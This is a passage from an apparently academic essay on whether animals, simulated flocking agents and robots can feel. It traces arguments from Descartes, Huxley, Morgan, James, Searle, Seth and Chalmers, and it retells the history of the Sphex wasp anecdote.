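Near the end of the letter to More, Descartes says that he is speaking of thought, not of life or sensation, and that he doesn't deny animals sensation "in so far as that depends on a part of the body". When a sheep sees a wolf, light enters its eye, its nerves respond and it runs. Descartes grants all of that, but whether he thinks the sheep feels fear depends on what he means by "thought". If the word covers every conscious state, the sheep feels nothing, but if it means something closer to judgement, the sheep may be terrified. His remark that our kind of sensation includes thought supports the first reading. So does his comment that his opinion clears people of any suspicion of crime when they kill and eat animals, which would be strange if he thought they suffered. The biologist Thomas Huxley adopted the first reading in *On the Hypothesis that Animals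 Are Automata, and Its History* (1874), according to which animals "eat without pleasure, cry without pain".

### Loeb's tropisms and Morgan's canon

Early in the twentieth century Jacques Loeb, a physiologist at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, argued that simple animals are machines, without relying on any claim about souls. He explained an insect's approach to a lamp as a tropism, a turn forced by the stimulus. Light that falls more strongly on one eye changes the muscle tension on one side of the body. The animal turns until both eyes receive equal light, then goes straight ahead. In 1918 Loeb described a real machine that steered towards a lamp on the same principle, much as Braitenberg's imaginary carts do. He saw no more reason to attribute a sensation of brightness to the lower animals than to the machine.

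If turning towards the light were our only evidence about the insect, Loeb would be right that it gives us no more reason to attribute experience to the insect than to the machine. It wouldn't follow that the insect sees nothing, since a person's pupils shrink in bright light by a simple reflex and the person still sees the light.

Biologists often cite another principle on this question, Morgan's canon, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan set out in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Under the canon, we shouldn't explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. For example, if a dog opens a gate by lifting the latch with its head, we shouldn't say that it understands latches when it could have hit on the movement by chance and repeated it because it worked.

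The canon doesn't require us to assume that animals feel nothing, though people sometimes quote it as if it did. A lower mental faculty is still a mental faculty. Morgan thought that a very large share of what animals do is "intelligent adaptation through association founded on sense-experience". On this account the dog learns because it has sensations and connects them. Morgan replaced reasoning with experience in the explanation, but he didn't replace experience in turn. His method also starts from the psychologist's own consciousness and works outwards to other minds. Many people have regarded Morgan as a forerunner of behaviourism, which tried to do psychology without reference to consciousness, but Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, who have studied the history of the canon, argue that his mature view was severely at odds with it.

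The canon sensibly rules out Edmund Selous's idea that starlings in a flock share thoughts, because birds that watch their neighbours can turn together without sharing thoughts. It does not address whether a starling has any subjective experience of watching its neighbours.

### The wasp that supposedly never learns

The digger wasp *Sphex* is a favourite example of mindless routine among writers on the mind. The female paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone once more. In the usual version of the story she never stops doing this, and one wasp did it forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such unknowing, mechanical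 cleverness. The philosopher Daniel Dennett repeatedly referred to the story over some thirty years.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the history of this anecdote. Hofstadter and Dennett took it from Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who wrote a popular book about the brain in 1963. Wooldridge seems to have found it in *The Science of Life*, a 1931 work that H. G. Wells wrote with two biologists. That book names the French naturalist Henri Fabre as the experimenter and, in the same paragraph, reports that an American *Sphex* gave up the routine after a few trials and dragged her prey straight into her burrow. Wooldridge left out both Fabre and the American wasp.

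Fabre's results, published in 1879, were mixed. The wasp that repeated her routine forty times belonged to a colony in which every wasp he tested was just as persistent. At a second colony some distance away, the wasps stopped repeating the routine after two or three trials, or a few more. At a third site, the wasps repeated it every time. Fabre decided that the persistent wasps were the normal ones, but Keijzer points out that Fabre gave no reason.

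Later results also varied. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested the American wasp on several days. She stopped making the solitary visit after about four repeats on two of those days and after seven on another. In the 1930s Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repeats from a related species that hunts caterpillars, while in 1959 Walter Teschner got only three or four from another. Jane Brockmann published the most systematic test in 1985. She moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as fifteen different places around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the routine by dragging the prey in, five gave up looking for it, and four failed to finish for other reasons.

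The visit may also have a purpose. Some wasps use it to turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp would have to learn a new way of turning. Brockmann thought that going back in was almost certainly an adaptation to the risk of prey getting stuck in the tunnel. The same insects can also do things that look far from mindless. The wasps Baerends studied kept several nests at once, each with a larva at a different stage. What a wasp found when she inspected a nest determined how many caterpillars she brought to it, sometimes as late as the next day.

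Keijzer suggests that the story survived all this because it suits opposite camps. Fabre, who believed that God had created each species with its instincts, could use it to set insects apart from human minds, while Wooldridge and Dennett could use it to suggest that human minds are mechanisms too. Keijzer also suggests that the wasp may look like a mere device because an experimenter who makes her repeat herself appears to control her completely. He cites an experiment in which displays that normally look alive stopped looking alive once viewers could start them at will. He offers both ideas as hypotheses. If the one about control is right, a sense of control can also remove the quick impression that makes a triangle look frightened, and the absence of that impression is no better evidence about feeling than its presence.

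Even if the popular version were true, and every digger wasp repeated the routine until the experimenter stopped, that would show only that the wasps learn poorly. They might still have feelings. A person who goes back to the kitchen eleven times to check the gas is also stuck in a loop, and may be miserable throughout. Nor is the fact that some wasps broke out of the loop evidence that they felt anything.

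### The argument in numbered steps

Descartes spelled out his reasoning about animals in a reply to critics of his *Meditations*, which Huxley quotes at length. When we fall, we throw out our hands to protect our heads without deciding to. Light reflected from a wolf could make a sheep run in the same way. Everything that animals do resembles what we do without the help of our minds, so we have had no reason to suppose that anything else is at work in them. Applied to feeling, the argument goes like this:

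1. A mechanism explains everything that the animal does.
2. We should not believe in anything that the explanation doesn't need.
3. So the animal feels nothing.

The claim that a mechanism explains everything is true of a boid, because Reynolds wrote the mechanism, but for a living animal it is still a prediction. Descartes explained movement by "animal spirits", a fine fluid running through the nerves, and no such fluid exists. The zebrafish formula covers only following. Still, most biologists, including many who believe that fish feel pain, expect that a complete account of a fish's movements would mention only physical causes. An objection to the argument should therefore not depend on that expectation being wrong.

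The rule against believing in unneeded things is harder to accept as it stands. It works well against things introduced as explanations. Selous proposed thought-transference to explain how flocks turn, so once local rules explain the turning, that reason for believing in it is gone. But experience wasn't introduced as an explanation. Someone with toothache doesn't believe in the ache because it explains why they are holding their jaw. If a physiologist traced every nerve and muscle involved in holding it, the patient would still have no reason to doubt that the tooth hurt.

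The rule is also too weak to support the conclusion. Having no reason to believe in a thing is different from having a reason to deny it. Jupiter had moons before Galileo turned a telescope on it, though nobody had needed them to explain anything. Descartes recognized this difference in his letter to More, where he said that the absence of thought in animals can't be proved. At most, the argument shows that an animal's movements, taken alone, give us no reason to think that it feels.

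A human brain consists of nerve cells, each of which responds to the signals and chemicals that reach it. No single cell has information about the person as a whole. If local physical causes explain everything people do, the same three steps lead to the conclusion that people feel nothing. Descartes could avoid this conclusion because he believed that an immaterial soul steers the human body by redirecting the animal spirits. Anyone who rejects such a soul can't use it to exempt humans from the argument.

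A defender of the argument can reasonably answer that it doesn't require us to conclude that humans are numb. Each of us knows that we feel, and we don't learn this by explaining our movements. We conclude that other people feel too because they resemble us in body, behaviour and origin. Huxley similarly says that nobody can absolutely prove that there is consciousness in anything but their own brain, but that analogy justifies us in assuming it in other people.

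The answer does protect humans, but it changes the argument. It makes likeness to a known case evidence of feeling, whether or not we need feeling to explain what the other creature does. A starling is like us in having a brain, nerves and eyes, and it shares part of our evolutionary history. So does a herring, though it is a more distant relative. A boid has none of these, only a position and a velocity. How much each similarity is worth is debatable, especially since each of us starts with only one known case, our own. But that debate is about anatomy, behaviour and descent, and it does not depend on whether a mechanism explains the animal's movements. Descartes himself had called likeness the very obvious argument for animal minds, but thought that other considerations outweighed it, including one about immortal souls.

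### Huxley's frogs and the French sergeant

Huxley thought physiology had made Descartes's view of animals "far more defensible" than it had been in Descartes's day. His evidence came mostly from injuries that cut off part of the nervous system.

A man whose spinal cord is severed in the middle of the back feels nothing when someone pinches or burns his feet, and he can't move his legs at will. But if someone tickles his soles, his legs draw up as vigorously as before the injury. The lower part of the cord still receives the signal and makes the muscles contract in the right sequence and with the right force to pull the feet away.

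Frogs do more. If an experimenter cuts a frog's spinal cord and puts acetic acid on its side below the cut, the frog wipes the acid off with the foot on that side. If that leg is held, the frog after a while reaches across and wipes with the other foot. A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain may live for months or even years. It swallows food put in its mouth but will starve rather than feed itself. It swims if thrown into water. If it is sitting on a hand that slowly tilts, it climbs with great care over the edge and settles on the back of the hand. It seems to be blind, but it jumps if something irritates its skin, and it avoids a book in its way, much as the man with blindsight walked around obstacles.

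Huxley found a human parallel in a French sergeant called F. A bullet had fractured the sergeant's skull in battle, and every two to four weeks afterwards he passed into an abnormal state for fifteen to thirty hours. He walked, ate, smoked and dressed himself, but pins and electric shocks produced no sign of pain, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once, while he was writing a letter to his general, his doctor pulled away the top sheet of paper, and then did the same with the sheets below it. The sergeant carried on each time, until he had signed a page with nothing else on it. He then appeared to read the letter over and made corrections on the blank paper where the words would have been.

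Huxley says it is impossible to prove whether the sergeant was conscious during his attacks, but he thinks the frog makes it reasonable to assume that the sergeant was a mere machine at such times. He infers that the frog feels nothing from the case of the man with the severed spinal cord, who reports no feeling in his legs. But the man speaks with his brain, which the injury has cut off from the lower cord, so he would report exactly the same if the lower cord did feel something. Huxley concedes that logic can't refute someone who argues this way. He falls back, as Descartes did in the second step of his argument, on the rule that we should treat what never appears as if it didn't exist.

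Huxley had reasoned from the spinal cord up to the brain, but his contemporary George Henry Lewes argued in the opposite direction. According to James's *Are We Automata?* (1879), Lewes started from the human brain, where feeling seems to guide action, and concluded that the spinal cord must have some feeling too, because it also acts so sensibly. James remarked that such arguments could "eat each other up to all eternity".

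### Conscious automata

Huxley made this case for Descartes but did not accept his conclusion. Complex things in nature develop out of simpler ones, so he thought it very unlikely that consciousness first appeared in humans. In each of us it grows from a glimmer, in infancy or on waking from sleep. Other vertebrates have a less developed form of the part of the brain that seems to be the organ of consciousness in us. He thought they therefore probably have a dimmer consciousness, with "trains of feelings" but no trains of thought, because they lack language. Given the amount of pain in nature, Huxley would have been glad to find Descartes right. But a mistake could have terrible consequences for domestic animals, so he wanted us to err on the side of treating them as creatures that feel.

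Huxley kept the other half of Descartes's view, that animals are automata. He held that changes in the brain produce sensations, emotions and desires, but he saw no evidence that these feelings ever change the brain. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam-whistle. The engine makes the whistle sound but is not influenced by it. Philosophers now call this view epiphenomenalism.

Huxley called a greyhound chasing a hare free as long as nobody holds it on a leash, because it is doing what it wants. He thought that light from the hare acts on the dog's brain, which produces both the running and the desire to catch the hare, and that the desire doesn't cause the running. He thought the same holds for people. The feeling of deciding to lift an arm is a "symbol" of the brain state that lifts it. "We are conscious automata," he wrote. He also quoted the eighteenth-century naturalist Charles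 Bonnet, who had imagined an automaton that performs all the actions of a man, and then added a soul that watches the movements and believes it causes them.

Huxley's evidence that feeling has no effect on behavior is weaker than his evidence that animals are automata. He points out that a frog without the front of its brain swims and jumps as well as a whole one. This shows that a frog can swim without whatever it has lost, but not that feeling has no effect in a frog that has it, just as a car rolling downhill with the engine off doesn't show that engines don't move cars. By Huxley's account, the injured frog no longer feeds itself or does anything else unless something disturbs it. Feeling may have prompted the frog to feed and act undisturbed before the injury, or the missing tissue may have done so, with feeling as a by-product. The operation removes the tissue and the feeling together,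 so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Why burns hurt

James had once drafted a defence of the conscious-automaton theory. By 1879 he thought that neither side had proved its case, and he looked for circumstantial evidence. Consciousness seemed to have evolved gradually, like an organ, and such organs generally have a use. He took this as evidence against the theory, which held that consciousness has no effect on behaviour.

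James also suggested how consciousness might be useful. A frog without its cerebral hemispheres responds so regularly that an experienced physiologist can make it croak or crawl on demand, whereas an intact frog is much harder to predict. James inferred that a large brain reacts to very slight influences, which makes it adaptable but also unreliable. He compared its activity to throwing dice, and suggested that consciousness could load the dice by strengthening the brain processes that serve the animal's interests and weakening the others. This would explain why we are most intensely conscious when we hesitate, for instance before a dangerous leap, and barely conscious of a practised habit.

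The idea about dice is speculative, and a brain can also weigh one signal against another by physical means. The ring attractor that Sayin and colleagues used for locusts does this by having one bump of activity suppress another.

James's argument from pleasure and pain is harder to dismiss. Harmful things such as burns, wounds, suffocation and hunger generally feel bad, while beneficial things such as eating when hungry and resting when tired generally feel good. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had explained this match by natural selection, which would kill off any breed that enjoyed what was bad for it. James gives the example of an animal that takes pleasure in suffocation, which would put its head under water and die within four or five minutes.

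But Spencer's explanation works only if pleasure affects what the animal does. Natural selection can favour one animal over another only if they differ in some way that affects their survival. If feelings have no effects, two animals that pull away from fire at the same speed will survive equally well, even if one feels agony and the other delight. Selection could not eliminate the one that feels delight, and it would be a coincidence that burning hurts. James concluded that feelings do have effects.

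James knew of exceptions, such as drunkenness, which is harmful but which many people enjoy. He replied that the exceptions concern things that are either not vital or not universal. Following the physiologist Adolf Fick, he said that if the rivers ran with alcohol, we would either hate it or have evolved nerves that could stand it.

A defender of Huxley can answer that the two animals are not really possible. On Huxley's view, brain states produce feelings, presumably in a regular way. Suppose the brain state that makes an animal pull away always produces pain, and the one that makes it approach always produces pleasure. Selection then favours animals whose brains make them withdraw from fire, and the pain comes with the withdrawal. The pain can be a reliable sign of the brain state without causing anything, just as a locomotive driver can tell from the whistle that there is steam in the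 boiler, even though the whistle does not move the train.

This reply restores the match, but it has to assume what James found suspicious, that withdrawal goes with pain and approach with pleasure rather than the reverse. If feelings do nothing, either pairing would have served the animal equally well. Huxley can call the actual pairing a basic fact of nature, and every theory has to stop somewhere, but this fact is remarkably convenient for his theory. James anticipated the move when he said that only some prior "rational harmony" between feelings and their causes could rescue the automaton theory, and that its scientific supporters would scoff at such a thing. His argument doesn't refute Huxley, but it makes the steam-whistle comparison less believable than it seems when one considers only frogs.

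Another reply is that the pain is the brain state, described differently. Pain then does whatever the brain state does, including pulling the hand out of the fire, and natural selection can act on it. But this reply abandons Huxley's view that feelings have no effect on the body.

### What the debate means for rule models

Huxley and James disagree about whether feeling affects behavior, but whichever of them is right, the success of a rule model is poor evidence against feeling in animals.

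If Huxley is right, feeling has no effect on how a zebrafish swims. Two zebrafish with identical nervous systems would move the same way even if only one of them could feel. The BioPD formula would fit both equally well, so its fit would not be evidence that a zebrafish lacks experience.

If James is right that feeling changes what an animal does, a model that leaves out those changes should make wrong predictions somewhere. A model that predicted everything a zebrafish did, and left no room for feeling to influence it, would be a serious problem for his view. BioPD predicts far less than that, and even its rules for following may already include unlabelled effects of feeling. If a young zebrafish is attracted by the sight of another fish, and the attraction makes it swim, then the attraction affected what Li and colleagues measured, just as people's wish not to bump into strangers presumably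 affects the rules that fit pedestrians.

A model's failure to predict an animal's behavior wouldn't show that the animal feels anything either. A flocking formula would also make wrong predictions about a boid whose programmer had added a variable called "hunger".

The debate bears more directly on boids, because Reynolds's program completely specifies how they behave. Once the program has its starting positions, arithmetic determines every later step, leaving no room for feelings to influence the outcome as James thought ours do. A follower of James therefore has a reason to deny that boids feel. Huxley would need a different reason, since he didn't think feelings influenced behavior. He could say that a boid has no brain, or anything like one, to produce them. People who identify feelings with physical processes can't settle the question from the program's completeness, because feelings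 might be among the processes that run the program. They have to say which processes count as feelings, and whether a computer running boids contains any.

### "We are machines, and we feel"

People sometimes reply to the "only a machine" argument that human beings are physical mechanisms and human beings feel, so at least some mechanisms feel. The reasoning is valid, but Descartes would have denied that we are entirely mechanisms. Huxley agreed that we are, as did the philosopher John Searle, whose Chinese room argument tries to show that running a program is not enough for understanding. Anyone who agrees with them can't conclude that a starling, a herring or a boid feels nothing merely because it is a machine.

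But the argument shows only that a machine can feel, not which machines do. Anyone who wants to extend it from humans to herring or boids has to identify what makes humans feel, and then find it in the herring or boids.

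## The view that only living bodies can feel

John Searle thought that brains produce minds through their biology, much as leaves produce sugar, and that no computer program could do the same just by imitating the results. On this view, a starling may feel something as it flies in a flock, but a boid can't, even if both turn by the same rules.

### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank of Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People say the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions it, and Schank's program could answer such questions too.

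Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room. He reads no Chinese, and Chinese characters are "meaningless squiggles" to him.
2. People outside pass in one batch of Chinese writing, then another, with rules in English for matching the two. The rules identify characters only by their shapes.
3. They pass in a third batch, with more rules that tell him which characters to hand back.
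4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program, and what he hands back answers.
5. He gets so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
6. He still understands no Chinese, though he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

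Searle's example is about understanding, not experience. He thought that expecting a program to produce pain or love was the same mistake as expecting it to produce understanding. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that people who reject his link between understanding and consciousness might think a robot could be conscious without understanding language. A herring doesn't understand language either, so applying the argument to feeling takes an extra step.

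### A flock worked out by hand

A person could run Reynolds's program by hand. Suppose someone in a locked room receives a sheet with 80 rows of numbers and instructions to subtract, divide, average and add them, as in the worked step for a single boid. Nobody tells the worker that the numbers are positions and velocities. Someone outside plots the finished sheets and sees a flock split around a pillar, but the worker has felt no urge to swerve and doesn't know there is a flock.

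Searle would say that the numbers in a boids simulation represent birds only to the people who use them that way. The same calculations could track the prices of two kinds of grain. Two boids that nearly touch on the screen may be stored far apart in the computer's memory, and their collisions involve no physical contact.

The obvious objection is that the worker isn't the boid. The equivalent objection to the Chinese room, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle adds that a stomach also takes things in, transforms them and produces something, so anyone who accepts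 the systems reply will have trouble denying that stomachs understand.

The point about stomachs only counts against the view that any program produces a mind. A more careful defender can hold that only certain programs do, and that neither a stomach nor a boid runs one of them. The answer about memorising is weaker when applied to feeling. It assumes that Searle would know about any understanding or feeling that went on in a part of him. Huxley made a similar assumption about the man with the severed spinal cord. Someone who memorised the flocking rules would notice no urge to swerve, but that doesn't tell us whether the boid has one. Searle's argument does remove one reason for thinking that boids feel, which is that they run a program that produces the right movements.

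### Storms that wet nothing

Searle also points out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and asks why a simulated mind should be different. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes the same point about weather forecasting computers in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025).

People sometimes reply that a simulated person would feel wet in the simulated storm. Seth rightly answers that this assumes computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute. But a computer that simulates an adding machine really does add, and Seth accepts that simulating a computation can be the real thing. His storm comparison therefore works only if experience is more like rain than like addition, and that needs a separate argument.

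We hardly need to settle this question for boids, because Reynolds didn't try to simulate whatever in a bird might produce feeling. The simulated locusts that Sayin and colleagues equipped with ring attractors come a little closer, since they contain a rough copy of a network of nerve cells. Searle considered the extreme case, a program that copies every nerve impulse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man running it by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse (a junction between nerve cells), until a Chinese answer came out. Searle found it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese. He thought the system would copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce a mind. Many people share his reaction, but we have no experience with anything like a plumbing system with trillions of valves.

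### What a living body does

Searle thought that things other than natural brains could have minds. He argued that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours could think, and that perhaps Martians with a different chemistry could too. They would need "causal powers" equal to those of a brain. For Searle, whether a different chemistry could provide those powers is a question for experiment, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis.

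But Searle doesn't identify these powers, so we can't check whether a herring has them. He says we attribute minds to apes and dogs because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us, with eyes, a nose and skin. A herring has those too. Searle also says we would stop attributing a mind to a robot once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour and that its material was irrelevant. He needn't say the same about a zebrafish just because BioPD fits its movements, since BioPD describes how the fish follows without showing that it runs any program.

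Seth tries to identify which features of living things matter for consciousness. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living things, though not necessarily all of them, are conscious. His argument starts from a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts signals from the senses and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. On this theory, what we experience is the brain's best guess about what is causing those signals.

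The brain also makes predictions about the body, mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. The predictions therefore serve as targets, and the brain adjusts the body to meet them. Seth suggests that emotions and moods depend on this regulation, which would explain why they feel good or bad while seeing a table generally doesn't.

He then argues that regulation occurs even in single cells. Some nerve impulses seem to protect the cell from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds, so the same impulse may both carry a signal and maintain the cell. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself, cells also continually rebuild their own parts and the boundary around them. Biologists call this autopoiesis, or self-production.

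Seth uses a theory called the free energy principle to connect perception with staying alive. To survive, an animal has to stay within a fairly small set of conditions. In the theory, the unexpectedness of a sensory signal s is −ln p(s), where p(s) is the signal's probability under the animal's model of the world. If a herring's model gives signals of water on its gills a probability of 0.9 and signals of air 0.001, their unexpectedness is about 0.1 for water and 6.9 for air. The animal can't calculate unexpectedness directly, but it can reduce free energy, a quantity that is never less than the unexpectedness. Under certain mathematical assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing errors in prediction. Seth thinks that metabolism and perception may both be ways of reducing free energy, though he says that the principle's larger claims are much debated.

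Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, shares Seth's conclusion and welcomes his defence of it, but thinks that relying so heavily on prediction is probably a mistake. With or without that emphasis, starlings differ clearly from boids. Much of what a starling does helps to keep it alive, and it dies if it stops eating. Nothing in a boid's three rules works to keep it going, and it disappears only when someone closes the program.

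### A boat that follows like a zebrafish

The robot boat that ran BioPD is a harder case because the argument about simulated storms doesn't apply to it. The boat has a hull, really gets wet, and can run into things.

Searle discusses a similar case, the robot reply, which holds that a computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs would understand what its symbols refer to. He answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out drive the motors, but he doesn't know this and still only matches shapes. Likewise, a man inside the boat could receive a number for the distance to the leader, apply the formula and hand out a speed without knowing that he was afloat. This suggests that connecting a program to sensors and motors doesn't give it a mind. It doesn't show that the whole boat, moving through real water,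 lacks whatever power brains have. Searle would surely say that the boat lacks this power, but he can't say what the power is.

Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) separates two forms of biological naturalism. Both imply that the boat feels nothing. According to the first, consciousness requires some ability or broad kind of mental organisation that computers can't match. The boat can only follow, so it falls far short of a frog, but someone who thinks that only organisation matters could deny that it feels anything for the same reason. A much better robot might meet this requirement. According to the second, even a robot that matched a frog in all these respects would feel nothing, because consciousness depends on finer details of what goes on in living tissue.

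Schwitzgebel finds little reason to accept this stricter form. It implies that two creatures could learn, cooperate and plan equally well while only one of them was conscious, so consciousness would make surprisingly little difference to what a creature can do. He also thinks intelligent life has plausibly evolved elsewhere in many different materials, and that it would be strange if only a few of them supported consciousness. The second objection is less of a problem for Seth, who allows that living things not based on carbon might be conscious.

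By Seth's standards, whether the boat could feel depends on which feature of life matters. Engineers could program it to return to its dock when its charge fell to 20 per cent and to slow down when its motor overheated. This would differ from giving a boid a number labelled "hunger", because a boat with a flat battery actually stops. Seth grants that robots could regulate themselves in a real, though non-biological, way. If regulation were all that mattered, such a boat would be a candidate for experience.

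The boat still wouldn't make its own hull, motor and circuits, which is the clearest reason Seth's stronger version excludes it. But according to *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical blog post, Schwitzgebel has replied to Seth that a robot could produce itself too, and that desktop computers arguably already do. If a boat continually rebuilt itself with material from the sea, Seth could count it as alive, since he says a conscious machine would have to be alive "in some relevant sense". His view would then exclude most robots built so far, but wouldn't rule out every possible robot.

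The philosopher Catherine Wilson excludes the boat on evolutionary grounds. In *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* (2018), she argues that consciousness evolved because it helps animals do things that are hard to automate, such as learning a new skill or staying alert in unpredictable situations. The boat has no ancestors that survived because they were conscious. Following a leader turned out to be quite easy to automate, so on her account a zebrafish's following is weak evidence that it feels. She allows that conscious synthetic animals may exist someday.

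### What would count as evidence

*In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad, 2024) proposes that such arguments focus on a single claim, which Saad calls the biological requirement. Under this requirement, anything that has an experience must also have a biological state, given the laws of nature in our world. Saad asks which evidence would bear on the requirement but doesn't defend it.

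The requirement is weaker than the claim that experiences are brain states. Someone might think that seeing depends partly on the brain and partly on the thing seen, or that it depends on a function that only a brain can carry out. Either view would exclude the boat. So refuting the claim that pain is a particular brain state wouldn't refute the requirement.

Brain research is weaker evidence than it may seem for the view that feeling requires a living body. Suppose scientists found a kind of nerve activity that occurred in people exactly when they felt pain. That activity would also have a function in the brain, and pain would correlate just as perfectly with that function. A machine that performed the same function might therefore feel pain without nerves. Saad adds that machines might also have experiences because of states that no human can be in, such as states of silicon.

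Some discoveries could tie consciousness more closely to brains while making conscious machines more likely. Saad imagines finding that consciousness requires a certain kind of feedback and that, among plausible non-living candidates, only computers that imitate brains have it. This would be evidence against consciousness in boids and the boat, but evidence for it in a detailed brain simulation.

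One clear case of a non-living thing with experiences would refute the claim that only living things can feel, but there is no agreed way to recognise one. Seth notes that all known conscious things are alive, and concludes that his view is no more speculative than the view that computation is enough for consciousness. The comparison is fair, but the pattern he notes is weak evidence that life is necessary. We accept other animals as conscious largely because they resemble us, so a non-living thing that did feel something would not be among the known cases.

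### Whether the requirement is arbitrary

Critics say biological naturalists merely stipulate that life matters. The critical post on Seth's article credits Leonard Dung with a simple version of their argument: only living things have some feature F, consciousness requires F, so only living things can be conscious. If F is the metabolism of living cells, it is easy to show that only living things have it, but much harder to show that consciousness requires it. If F is something broader, such as regulating one's own condition, machines may have it too. Kleiner similarly argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

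A reader commenting on *A biological crux for AI consciousness*, an online post about Saad's thesis, asks why the biological requirement deserves more attention than, for example, a claim that consciousness requires a temperature between 30 and 50 degrees Celsius. A starling, whose body temperature is a little above 40 degrees, would meet that requirement, but a herring in cold water would not. Hardly anyone would take the herring's temperature as a reason to deny that it feels, even though every person who has ever reported an experience had a body temperature in that range.

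The philosopher Matthias Michel, quoted in the same post, points out that we digest food, fight infections and keep breathing under general anaesthesia without being conscious of any of it. So bodily regulation isn't enough for consciousness, but it could still be necessary. We can't settle this by stopping an animal's metabolism, because its brain would stop working too, and we couldn't tell which of the two had ended its consciousness.

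Seth's account has an advantage over a rule about temperature because it would help answer James's question of why harmful things generally feel bad. If feelings reflect how well an animal is keeping itself alive, it makes sense that burns hurt. That gives some reason to connect feeling with bodily regulation. But explaining why living things have the feelings they do leaves open whether something with no body to protect could have other experiences, such as seeing blue. Seth suggests that perception in general may have evolved to help animals regulate their bodies, but even if it did, a feature that evolved for one purpose can later serve others.

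These gaps matter less if the conclusion is modest. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) separates arguments that consciousness in digital systems is improbable from arguments that it is impossible. Seth's argument is of the first kind, since he says that it isn't watertight and may be entirely wrong. It gives some reason to doubt that a boid or a robot boat feels anything, but it can't support the claim that neither could.

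### Alive, but perhaps without feeling

Even if only living things can feel, that doesn't show that any fish or bird does. Seth writes that there can be life without consciousness, and he leaves open what separates conscious living things from the rest. Yeast and oak trees meet the requirement of being alive as fully as starlings do. Someone could accept that requirement and still agree with Descartes that herring are only machines.

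People who connect consciousness with life also disagree about which living things are conscious. Seth cites the biochemist Nick Lane, who thinks the voltage across a bacterium's membrane may provide a physical basis for feeling. Wilson limits consciousness to animals that move and protect themselves. She thinks corals probably don't feel pain, because they are fixed to the sea floor and can't get away from what harms them. Her account allows that herring may be conscious and treats birds as clearly conscious, but it relies on what their nervous systems let them do, not just on the fact that they are alive.

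The possible reasons for this view also have different implications for cerebral organoids, which are small lab-grown clumps of brain tissue. Organoids are alive and can contain human nerve cells, but they have no body to regulate. They probably feel nothing if experience depends on regulating a body. If it depends instead on the causal powers of nerve tissue, as Searle thought, an organoid might be a better candidate for experience than a robot boat that manages its battery and navigates home on its own.

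## What Chalmers's account of consciousness implies for simple agents

Searle and Seth looked in living tissue for the feature of humans that accompanies feeling. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) looks for it in organisation and information, which leads him to suggest that even thermostats might have experience. His argument has several stages, and it is possible to accept the early ones without accepting the later ones that lead to thermostats.

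### Easy problems and the hard one

Chalmers calls questions such as how a brain processes sensory input, combines information and reports on its own states the easy problems of consciousness. They may take a great deal of work to solve, but we know what a solution would look like. Each is a question about how something performs a function, so describing a mechanism that performs it answers the question completely.

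The hard problem is why any of this processing comes with experience. Even if someone described completely how a starling picks out its neighbours and turns with them, we could still sensibly ask whether the starling experiences anything as it does this, and if so, why.

Flocking is an easy problem in this sense, and Reynolds solved it for boids. Chalmers uses flocking in these simulated birds as an example of an "emergent" property, one that may surprise us but that the facts about the individual boids fully explain. Suppose that in one frame the headings of four boids are drawn as arrows of length 1, three pointing east and one north. The average arrow points 0.75 east and 0.25 north, so its length is about 0.79. The length would be 1 if all four flew the same way and 0 if their headings cancelled out. Anyone who repeats this for every frame, and also checks how far apart the boids are,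 can tell whether they are flocking. Someone who accepted these measurements but still wondered whether the boids were flocking would have misunderstood the word.

For living starlings the work isn't finished, but what is missing is more mechanism.

Chalmers thinks the physical facts leave out the facts about experience. He sees no contradiction in the idea of a zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that has no experience. By contrast, an exact physical copy of liquid water must also be liquid. He concludes that nature must contain further laws connecting physical facts to experience, a view he calls naturalistic dualism. Physicists did something similar in the nineteenth century, when they failed to explain electromagnetism mechanically and added electric charge, with its own laws, to their list of basic things.

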